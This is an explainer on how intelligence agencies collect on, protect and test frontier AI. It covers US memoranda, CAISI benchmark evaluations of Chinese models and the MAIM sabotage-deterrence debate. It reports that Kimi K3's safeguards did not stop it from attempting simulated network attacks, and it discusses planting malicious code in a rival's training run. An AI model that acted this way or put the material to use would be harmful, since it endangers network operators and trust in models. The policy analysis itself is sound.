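# Intelligence and security agencies and frontier AI: collection, protection and limits

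## Why are intelligence agencies concerned with frontier AI?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A strong model helps its owner sift information, write software and find weaknesses in computer systems, so governments want to know what their rivals' models can do. The same abilities make a model worth stealing and useful to the intelligence services themselves. In April 2026 the US developer Anthropic demonstrated that its Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit flaws in software. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, treats that demonstration as background to the US executive order on frontier models that followed in June.

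Most of what intelligence agencies do about frontier AI is secret. Presidential memoranda, statutes and court filings document what governments have told their services to do. The public learns what the services then did, if at all, through leaks, anonymous officials and inference.

### What goes into a frontier model

The Biden White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually shortened to NSM-25, defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. The definition is relative, so a model stops counting as a frontier model when better ones appear. *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples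 and contrasts them with the AI of the preceding decade, when most systems did a single job, such as recognising faces or voices.

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. The developer starts with random numbers and uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust them over weeks or months, until the model predicts its training text well. Further rounds of training reward useful answers and completed tasks. Training takes compute (the chips and the electricity to run them), data, methods, and people who know how to make the methods work. An outsider who wants to catch up can get each of these by a different route.

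Compute is the easiest part of frontier AI to see and the hardest to steal. A data centre that draws hundreds of megawatts needs buildings, cooling plant and power lines, which satellites can photograph, and the best chips come from a handful of suppliers whose sales leave records. A country without enough chips has to buy them, smuggle them or make its own, and stolen chip designs help only if it has access to a factory that can manufacture them.

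Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can gather it, or from publishers who sell licences. Developers add costlier material, such as filtered collections, examples written by experts and practice tasks, which a thief can copy like any other file. Some methods appear in published papers, while others are trade secrets kept in code, internal notes and the memories of staff. An engineer who changes employer may lawfully take general skills but not confidential documents, and it is often hard to separate the two.

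A model's weights matter most to a spy because anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer and without paying to train it again, although running it still takes chips. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. NSM-25 listed weights first among "critical technical artifacts", meaning information that would substantially lower the cost for an outsider of recreating or using a model's abilities. In some cases, these also include training data and code. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (open-weight models), which leaves only the know-how to steal. Where the weights are private, a rival can still query the model through its public interface and train another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and it copies part of the model's ability without access to the weights.

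NSM-25 stated that foreign competitors had used research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and advanced cyber espionage to obtain American science. It also listed what it called gray-zone methods, such as a government requiring a foreign company to hand over technology or store its data locally as a condition of doing business. Counterintelligence in this field is difficult partly because several of these methods are lawful, or partly so, and a research partnership may be genuine.

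Outsiders cannot tell directly what a model can do from the inputs they can observe, since two data centres of the same size may produce models of quite different quality. Anyone with an account can test a model that is on sale, but outsiders can judge a model that its developer keeps in-house only by inference or with an insider's help.

### Four kinds of state activity

A state's intelligence and security agencies do four separate things involving frontier AI, which public debate often conflates. They collect information on AI sectors abroad and help protect developers at home against theft and sabotage. They also test new models for dangerous abilities and sometimes restrict access to those models. Finally, they use models in their own work, for instance to translate intercepted material or look for software flaws.

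The legal position differs for each activity. Collection targets foreigners, who have few rights against it under the collecting state's law. Protection takes place on private companies' networks, so it depends largely on their consent. Testing can be voluntary or compulsory, and restrictions require a legal power, such as export control. Agencies' own use of AI raises the question of what they may do with information about their country's citizens.

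One agency may do all four. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, advises companies on the security of AI systems, has taken part in classified testing of models, and runs frontier models itself. A developer may therefore have the same agency as its adviser, examiner and customer, and those roles can conflict. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful in the right hands but dangerous if it leaks. Fudan University describes a split of this kind in Washington in June 2026, when the Commerce Department worried mainly about leakage of Anthropic's models while the NSA valued what they could do. This is an outside interpretation based on American press reports, but the two interests follow fairly clearly from the departments' different jobs.

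### The main bodies

In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) coordinates the 18 organisations of the intelligence community and sets their priorities, but does not run most of them day to day. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) recruits human sources abroad and analyses information from all sources. The NSA collects signals intelligence (intercepted communications and data) and sets security requirements for the government's most sensitive networks. It deals with AI companies through its AI Security Center. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads the work against foreign spies inside the country and investigates the theft of trade secrets. It also has a seat on an AI task force that the Justice Department announced on 5 November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The Cybersecurity and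 Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, does not spy but helps civilian agencies and the operators of services such as power grids and hospitals defend their networks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and is not an intelligence agency either. It tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP anonymously that the center had recently been drawn closer to the White House, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to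 the AP's specific questions about the center.

An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI*. CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* names a "Super Intelligence Security Center" at the NSA as a co-author of new guidance, which is presumably the AI Security Center under a new name. Most of the relevant documents predate the order and use the older names. They also mention the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense.

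The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), Britain's counterpart to the NSA, collects signals intelligence and conducts cyber operations. Its public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises companies and public bodies and helps them after attacks. China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) spies abroad, hunts spies at home and protects the Communist Party's hold on power. The United States divides the first two jobs mainly between the CIA and the FBI.

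### A technology that the state did not build

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, likened AI to nuclear and space technology when he presented NSM-25 in October 2024. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers on those technologies had directly inspired the memorandum. One was NSC-68 of 1950, which recommended a massive build-up of nuclear and conventional arms. CSIS calls the analogy imperfect because NSM-25 proposed no arms build-up.

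A larger difference, which Sullivan himself pointed out, is that private companies lead the development of AI. NSM-25 noted that the security establishment had pioneered radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion, but that the recent shift in AI had "occurred mostly outside of Government". When the US government wanted nuclear weapons or stealth aircraft, it paid for the research, chose the contractors, cleared their staff and classified the results, and nobody else could buy the product. A frontier model begins as the commercial property of a company, which decides when to release it and sells access to the public, including foreign customers. A hostile service can therefore study the model by buying a subscription.

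AI companies also recruit from all over the world, whereas a weapons laboratory can require citizenship and a security clearance. NSM-25 held that the American AI industry depends in substantial part on people who moved to the country. It declared the lawful entry of skilled foreigners a national security priority, and it also told agencies to guard against insiders. Both positions are defensible, since losing talent to a rival may do as much harm as losing secrets, but pursuing both requires careful vetting rather than exclusion.

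An episode in June 2026 shows how an older policy tool, export controls, can disrupt a frontier AI company. According to Fudan University's analysis, which relies on reports by Axios and Reuters, the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that two of its newest models now fell under export controls. The controls covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. Anthropic switched off access to both models worldwide in response, and sent technical staff to discuss with the department how to restore it. An export rule that covers foreigners inside the country has little effect on a defence contractor whose staff are all citizens, but it can force a company with an international workforce and customers worldwide to withdraw its product.

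The US government has also become a buyer of frontier AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the June memorandum records that in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The memorandum, the Trump White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), orders agencies to speed up purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, were available to the military but not to the public. Intelligence services are not used to having worse tools than the public can buy, and this gives the AI companies bargaining power that few arms suppliers have had.

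### Two memoranda and a task force

NSM-25, issued on 24 October 2024, was the first of the two presidential documents that frame American policy. Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had required it. The memorandum ran to nearly 40 pages, by CSIS's count, and dealt almost entirely with frontier models, leaving out most AI from 2012 to 2022. It covered American leadership in AI development, national security agencies' adoption of AI, and international governance, with provisions on visas, electricity, espionage and model testing. An unnamed senior Biden administration official quoted by CSIS described it as a formal charter for the AI Safety Institute, now CAISI. A separate framework, published the same day, set rules for agencies' own use of all kinds of AI, and a classified annex covered other matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

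President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but NSM-25, the memorandum it had commissioned, stayed in place for more than sixteen months. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance" on 5 June 2026. Three days earlier, Trump had signed the executive order on frontier models, which gives the NSA and CISA, among others, tasks connected with the models' release (Federal Register, 2026). NSPM-11 is shorter than NSM-25 and addresses a narrower group, the "national security enterprise", which means the Department of War, the intelligence community and other agencies with a national security role. Its recipients do not include the Secretary of Commerce, to whom NSM-25 was addressed, and the text does not mention CAISI. But it covers the technology more broadly. It applies to AI as federal statute defines it, and its "AI technology stack"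 runs from chips, servers and cloud services through data and models to finished applications. It contains clauses on collecting intelligence about foreign AI, helping companies protect theirs, and the government's own use of AI, and it called for a new classified annex within 90 days.

Fudan University reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees considerable continuity between the Biden administration's policy and NSPM-11 in how they assign responsibility for the use of AI. The Biden administration put more weight on civilian testing and international norms, while NSPM-11 works through contracts and through the military and intelligence agencies.

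The two memoranda have nearly the same legal force, and it is limited. A presidential memorandum is an instruction that executive branch officials must follow within the law, but it is not a statute. Both documents leave intact the powers Congress has given to departments, depend on Congress for money, and state that they create no right enforceable in court against the government. A citizen or company therefore cannot sue just because an agency has ignored a clause, although they can still bring a claim under a statute or the Constitution. Neither memorandum by itself imposes duties on AI companies. NSPM-11 refers to partnerships with "willing" firms, and the government's leverage over the others is its power to end their contracts. CSIS noted the same limit in NSM-25, which directed the White House to "coordinate" the building of power lines and data centres because Congress, the states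 and local governments held much of the authority. A later president can also cancel a memorandum with a signature, as happened to NSM-25 after about nineteen months.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced in a social media post that the DNI, Jay Clayton, would lead a new White House task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, and says that the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. The White House later told the Associated Press, in a story carried by La Nación, that Trump had formally established the body, and press reports describe a charter that gives it 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. In the post, which ETV Bharat's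 *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reproduces, Trump gave the force the task of coordinating federal policy and contacts with companies, consumers and religious organisations, but mentioned no power to command a developer. Much of this is far from the DNI's usual work, which is to coordinate intelligence rather than regulate a domestic industry.

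## How do governments learn what rival AI sectors can do?

### From a priority to a report

Coordinating intelligence starts with the National Intelligence Priorities Framework, a ranked list of the countries and subjects the president and the National Security Council most want to know about. The DNI keeps it current. The agencies need a ranking because they never have enough linguists, satellites or case officers (the staff who recruit and run human sources) to cover everything.

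A priority such as "Chinese AI" is too broad to act on, so officials break it into requirements, which are questions specific enough to answer. For example, a satellite operator can check whether power lines now run to a particular data centre, but can't answer "How good are China's models?"

Each requirement then goes to an agency with the means to meet it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes how this works for commercial satellite images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency establishes what images the intelligence agencies and the military need, and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the government's spy satellites, buys most of them. The committee complained that the purchases matched the stated needs poorly, causing friction between the two agencies and shortfalls in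 basic mapping imagery. Even a requirement high on the list may therefore go unmet.

Raw material is rarely usable as it arrives, so specialists first decrypt and translate intercepts or measure buildings in photographs. Analysts then compare the results with other sources and write an assessment. A standing directive requires them to describe how reliable their sources are, state how confident they are and separate assumptions from evidence. The committee's bill would make such standards law. The assessment goes to policymakers, whose follow-up questions become new requirements.

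The share of this effort that concerns AI is secret. The DNI disclosed a fiscal year 2027 request of $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two US intelligence budgets. The committee put its detailed recommendations in a classified annex.

### What American agencies have orders to collect

Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 orders the DNI to "prioritize the collection and analysis of foreign AI technologies, across the AI technology stack". It extends to foreign uses of AI, and to foreign governance and policies that threaten US national security, economic security or "strategic competitiveness". The White House counted data labelling and the security measures around models as parts of the stack, so the order also covers how rival developers protect their models. NSM-25 had ordered a review of intelligence priorities with a more defensive aim, to detect foreign threats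 to the American AI sector.

The wording is broad. "Foreign" includes allies, and on a literal reading a European rule that hampered American developers could count as a policy that threatens competitiveness. It is not publicly known whether the agencies read it that way. The reference to competitiveness also raises the old distinction between spying for security and spying for profit. President Biden's 2022 executive order on signals intelligence allowed the collection of foreign trade secrets only to protect national security, not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Section 4(e) requires the Secretary of State to develop a strategy for sharing the DNI's findings with allies, but does not mention passing what the agencies learn to American developers.

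Section 4(e) of NSPM-11 sets no deadline and requires no report, although most of the neighbouring clauses set deadlines of 90 or 120 days. Outsiders therefore have no date on which to ask whether the DNI has complied, though the classified annex may set one.

Intelligence on technology is often most useful to departments that do no spying, such as the Commerce Department when it decides on an export licence. Section 6623 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for 2026 (U.S. Congress, 2025) gave the DNI 60 days to develop a strategy for collecting, analysing and distributing foreign intelligence on "critical and emerging technologies". The strategy must also cover sharing with the agencies responsible for regulation, research, public health, export control and financial measures. The Act became law on 18 December 2025, so the strategy was due in mid-February 2026, and the DNI had another 30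 days to send Congress a copy. Section 6623 does not name AI or require the strategy to be published. The Act is much more specific about biotechnology, with a plan for sharing intelligence with allies and companies and a separate strategy for filling gaps in what the agencies know about Chinese investment.

A bill for 2027 before the U.S. Congress would tie intelligence to export decisions. Section 709 would require a written risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Secretary licenses an export of American model weights, chipmaking equipment or advanced AI chips, or before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the intelligence community's joint assessments, would prepare it with the CIA, the NSA and the State Department's intelligence bureau. Each assessment would cover ten subjects, including the recipient's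 own export controls, its dealings with China and Russia, any known or suspected transfers to them, and whether American agencies and companies could notice a leak in near real time.

The Senate Intelligence Committee argued that one bad export decision could erode American military and intelligence advantages for years and would be hard to reverse. It also said it knew of no formal mechanism that gives the president and Congress a full assessment in advance, although Congress already requires such assessments for other high-stakes exports.

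The gap is real, but Section 709 may be too blunt a remedy. It sets no minimum size for an export and exempts no ally, so a small shipment to Britain would need the same 90 days as a huge one to the Persian Gulf. One of the ten subjects is whether an export "would reinforce United States artificial intelligence dominance". To address it, intelligence analysts would have to come close to judging American policy, which they normally avoid. The committee approved the whole bill by 14 votes to 3 on 20 May 2026, but that is weak evidence of support for this section in particular. The House intelligence committee has approved its own version, which according to ExecutiveGov would spend significantly more on frontier models for intelligence collection and cyber operations. Section 709 will become law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

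### What each source can show

Only a few companies sell the machines that make advanced chips, so customs declarations and those companies' published accounts show roughly how many machines a country has bought. That number limits how many chips its factories can produce. Engineers can also buy a finished chip and take it apart to work out which factory made it and by what process. Trade records are weakest on smuggling, since a server bought lawfully in one country may be shipped to another under a false description. They also cannot establish a factory's yield, the share of chips on each silicon wafer that work. Factory managers discuss yields with head office and customers, so intercepted messages may contain the figure. An employee who agrees to talk might also reveal plans for the next production line.

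Satellites can photograph large data centres during construction, and infrared images can show whether a site is giving off heat and so probably running. Planning notices, tenders and power contracts often name the owner and the intended capacity. Analysts cannot see from above which chips are in the racks or who is using them. A site's location doesn't reliably show who uses it either, because a Chinese developer can rent chips in another country. Identifying the user usually takes billing records, intercepted messages or a source who works there.

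The White House's definition of the stack leaves out people, although **talent** is one of the easier subjects to study openly. Research papers list their authors and where they work, and job advertisements show what skills a company lacks. Analysts can follow researchers from university to company and notice when a group moves together. This becomes harder when companies stop publishing. A conversation at a conference may then reveal more than a database, if the person asking knows enough to understand the answer.

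Public evidence on **methods** comes from technical papers, released code and open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model can see its size and internal design, but the files do not include the training data or most details of how the model was trained. A better training method also does not produce buildings or shipments that outsiders can observe. Intercepted internal discussions or an insider can reveal one, so secret sources probably add most to the public evidence in this area.

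Governments can test rival models that are on sale or free to download, which largely removes the need for espionage. Testing does not work for models that developers keep in-house, which may be months ahead of anything the public can use. Testers also cannot easily tell how a developer obtained a model's abilities, for example whether it trained the model on the answers of an American rival's model.

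**Applications** matter because a country with weaker models may still use them more widely or in more dangerous ways. Download counts and subscriber numbers give some idea of civilian use, and military tenders sometimes name the product a unit wants to buy. Classified use is much harder to see. In Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*, published in the summer of 2025, Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, said there was still "a huge gap" in understanding how far China had moved to use DeepSeek's models for military and intelligence purposes. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to assess regularly how quickly American national security bodies were adopting AI compared with rivals such as China, which requires knowing how quickly those rivals are adopting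 it.

Secret sources can also be unreliable. An engineer on an intercepted call may be exaggerating to please a superior, and a paid informant has a reason to embellish. Analysts therefore look for agreement between independent sources, such as an informant's account of a new data centre and a photograph of its substation.

### Testing Chinese models in the open

CAISI uses published methods to find out what Chinese models can do, which is an intelligence question. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to make sure that a poor result would not be due to a set-up mistake.

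CAISI used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) in five fields. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so developers could not easily have trained their models on the answers. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Anthropic Opus 4.6 | OpenAI GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 44 | 60 | 78 |
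| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | Abstract reasoning | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

To combine such results, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

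p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. A computer finds the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, weighting the five fields equally. On CAISI's converted scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each with a margin of error of just under 30 points. Every additional 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task.

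CAISI then plotted the ability of leading American and Chinese models against their release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, so CAISI estimated the lag from the gap between their releases, which was about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model appeared to match American models that were only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw the results, which protects against picking unflattering ones afterwards.

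The eight-month lag depends on which tests are included and how the fields are weighted. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind in cyber tasks and on both non-public benchmarks, but beat Opus 4.6 in all three mathematics contests. This could mean that DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known public tests, or that the contests have become too easy to separate strong models. The comparison also leaves out anything developers in either country had not yet released. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, which may matter more than the lag to a company choosing a supplier.

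CAISI also looks at how many people use a model and how it treats political subjects. In November 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model up to that point. In its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month. Its answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the Communist Party talking points in CAISI's question set, compared with 7% in English, so an analyst who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

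Governments can test a new model within a week of its release. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' notice before the weights were due. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, counting partial progress, but never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that outcome in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

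In another test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. For somebody who runs a poorly defended network, that one success is more relevant than Kimi K3's gap with the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route to the goal. Their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 was also based only on the browser test, so it is less certain than the scores of other models.

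### Estimating a training run from a power supply

When a model is not available for testing, analysts can estimate how much computing its developer could have used to train it. They multiply the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the share of that speed put to use, and the length of the training run. The following example uses a hypothetical site.

Suppose satellite images and power contracts suggest a data centre that draws 300 MW.

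1. Cooling and other overheads take part of the power. With an overhead factor of 1.3, about 231 MW (300 ÷ 1.3) is left for the computers.
2. If each chip, with its share of the server and network, draws 1.4 kW, the site can run about 165,000 chips.
3. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and the developer achieves 40% of that in practice, the site performs about 6.6 × 10^19 useful operations a second.
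4. Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 5 × 10^26 operations (FLOP).

Utilisation and duration are hard to observe from outside. The total falls to about 2 × 10^26 if utilisation is 25% and the run lasts 60 days, and rises to about 8.5 × 10^26 if utilisation is 50% and the run lasts 120 days. That is a fourfold range even with the power, overhead and type of chip fixed, and in practice those are uncertain too. If the operator has installed chips that do half as much work per kilowatt, every estimate of the total halves.

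The result is better understood as a limit on what the site could do than as a measurement of what it did, because the operator may be serving customers rather than training a model, or splitting the machines between several projects. The developer may also be training across several sites, in which case the estimate is too low. Even an exact figure would not establish how good the resulting model is or what the developer intends to do with it. Such estimates are most useful for ruling out claims, such as that a company with a 5 MW site has just completed one of the world's largest training runs.

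### How good have the estimates been?

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the American intelligence community had been "caught off guard" by the release, Hindustan Times reported. He also accused the agencies of doing a "crappy job" of tracking China's progress and said their penetration of Chinese technology companies was "still quite low". Warner's view carries weight because he receives classified briefings. But he did not specify what the agencies had missed, and no public document shows what they had told policymakers beforehand.

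Some of the information was public. In late December 2024 DeepSeek had published a technical report on the model underlying R1, which described a training run on 2,048 Nvidia chips. On the power assumptions used above, a cluster of that size draws less than 4 MW, far too little to stand out in a satellite image. The figure excludes experiments before the main run, but it shows how a search for giant data centres could miss an important model. The failure may have come as much from poor attention and technical judgement as from a lack of access to secrets. If so, recruiting more informants would only partly fix it.

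Even an accurate assessment of DeepSeek's models would soon have been out of date. In CAISI's later tests, the January version of R1 solved 25.4% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the May update solved 44.6%, and V3.1, released in August, solved 54.8%.

Unaudited estimates of Chinese chip production have also varied. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. In September, Bloomberg reported from unnamed sources that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 for 2025.

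Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Huawei's leading chip combines two pieces of silicon, so counting the pieces gives twice the number of chips. Analysts must also decide whether to include silicon that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC reportedly made for Huawei through intermediaries. These choices can change an estimate enough to affect policy arguments. A low estimate suggests that export controls are working, while a high one lets an American chipmaker argue that China will manage without its products.

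The public record probably makes the agencies look worse than they are. A failure becomes known when a politician complains about it, whereas a correct warning usually stays classified. Outsiders cannot work out the agencies' average accuracy from a handful of known mistakes.

### More collection and the fear of a race

The argument for more collection is strongest where open evidence is scarce, as it is for unreleased models, secret methods and military uses. Officials still have to decide on export licences and budgets, and without secret sources they may assume the worst. The Senate Intelligence Committee says its 2027 bill would provide more resources to recruit intelligence officers and expand collection against American adversaries. Any attempt to deter a rival's programme or verify a treaty would also require better knowledge of that programme.

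Critics worry that estimates will overstate rivals' capabilities and that each side will then speed up in response to the other. Analysts tend to suffer more for missing a threat than for overstating one, and secrecy keeps outsiders from correcting them. Officials who want larger budgets and companies that want lighter regulation can both use an alarming estimate. For example, a lobbyist could cite DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro to say that China was two months behind, while CAISI's tests supported a gap of eight months.

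The usual historical warning is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the supposed gap in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of new satellite photographs, the intelligence community had cut its estimate of the existing Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The United States later deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Historians disagree about how much the false alarm contributed to this, since the armed services and Congress had other reasons to want missiles.

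This episode supports both camps, because inflated estimates fed the alarm and better collection ended it. The photographs could settle the argument because a launcher is large and countable. A picture of a data centre doesn't answer the main question, which is what a rival's AI can do, and a secret informant's report, however accurate, would persuade few people outside government. Published tests come closer to settling such arguments, because other laboratories can repeat many of them and dispute the choice of benchmarks.

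The agencies could apply the same discipline to their secret estimates by giving ranges, naming the assumptions that matter most and checking the results later. Section 709 would help a little, since it would require each export assessment to be unclassified, with any secrets in an annex. But the assessments would go only to the president and the congressional intelligence committees, and neither would have to publish them.

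## Could intelligence services deter a rival's AI project or verify an agreement?

Besides informing officials, intelligence on rival AI sectors could help a government find a rival's most dangerous project and threaten to sabotage it, or check that a rival was keeping an agreement to limit such projects. Both uses are mainly theoretical. No treaty yet limits the training of frontier models, and public debate about sabotage has been mostly among researchers.

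### The case for threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the best-known case in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. Their subject is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect rivals to stop any state from building it alone, and they call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after absorbing a nuclear strike. The argument needs four premises:

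1. A state that alone had superintelligence could overpower its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everybody. Rivals will therefore treat an attempt to build it alone as a threat to their survival.
2. They can see the attempt in time to act.
3. They can disable the project, or set it back far enough to matter.
4. The state making the attempt knows this, believes the threat and holds back.

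The sabotage of a rival's AI project would begin with covert interference in training runs and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres. Intelligence services would have to find the project and would probably carry out the covert steps.

Mazarr, of the American think tank RAND, disputes the motive for attacking a rival's AI project in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country control over the rest. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that AI systems able to do AI research without people could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Nobody can settle this yet, and deterrence depends on what leaders believe in any case. Mazarr says most reports suggest that Chinese experts see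 a gradual competition. If China's leaders agree, they have little reason to risk a war over an American data centre.

### Can a state see the decisive project?

Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier training takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to hide easily, and that most developers' security is too lax to keep out a capable state. Their main red line, the act that would trigger sabotage, is a large fleet of AI systems engineering the next generation of AI by themselves.

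Satellites cannot detect that, so a foreign service would need an informant or access to the developer's network. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, adds that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be. A model trained to write better software usually also gets better at AI research, and engineers can extend its abilities after training. A state could therefore approach the red line through many small improvements, none of which would clearly justify an attack.

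Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that line lies. But a government would notice a cyberattack that took down its power grid, whereas it might not know whether a rival had crossed a red line on AI, which is a worse problem than uncertainty about the response.

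Abecassis also thinks automated research could move too fast for a rival to identify it and respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expected the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spying alone. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish an act that it needs inspections to detect. He would apply the threat earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders could monitor these far more easily, but the threat would then cover a lot of harmless computing.

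### Can it disable the project?

Damage to a training run may not last, because developers track a model's performance closely and save copies during training, so they can return to the last good one. Abecassis also cites Stuxnet, the computer worm discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. By his account, it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, American and Chinese players slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them. Such games are weak evidence, since their designers decide how well an attack works.

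Physical attacks could do more, but there are many targets. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, according to Mazarr's later summary.

A delay might still be valuable to the saboteur. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's review of this debate, counts six months as a success. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind comparable American models, so a six-month delay could close most of that gap if Chinese developers kept working at their usual pace. But Delaney expects that sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would provoke the United States, so China might have to slow down as well. He also suggests that China could, with fewer resources, plant malicious code in an American training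 run, or merely claim to have done so, and leave the US government unsure whether to trust its own models for military work.

### Would the rival back down?

Rehman and colleagues argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter a rival, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well continue. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also block the attack, so states have reason to work quickly and in secret. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side scrutinised the other's projects and might start a war after misreading them.

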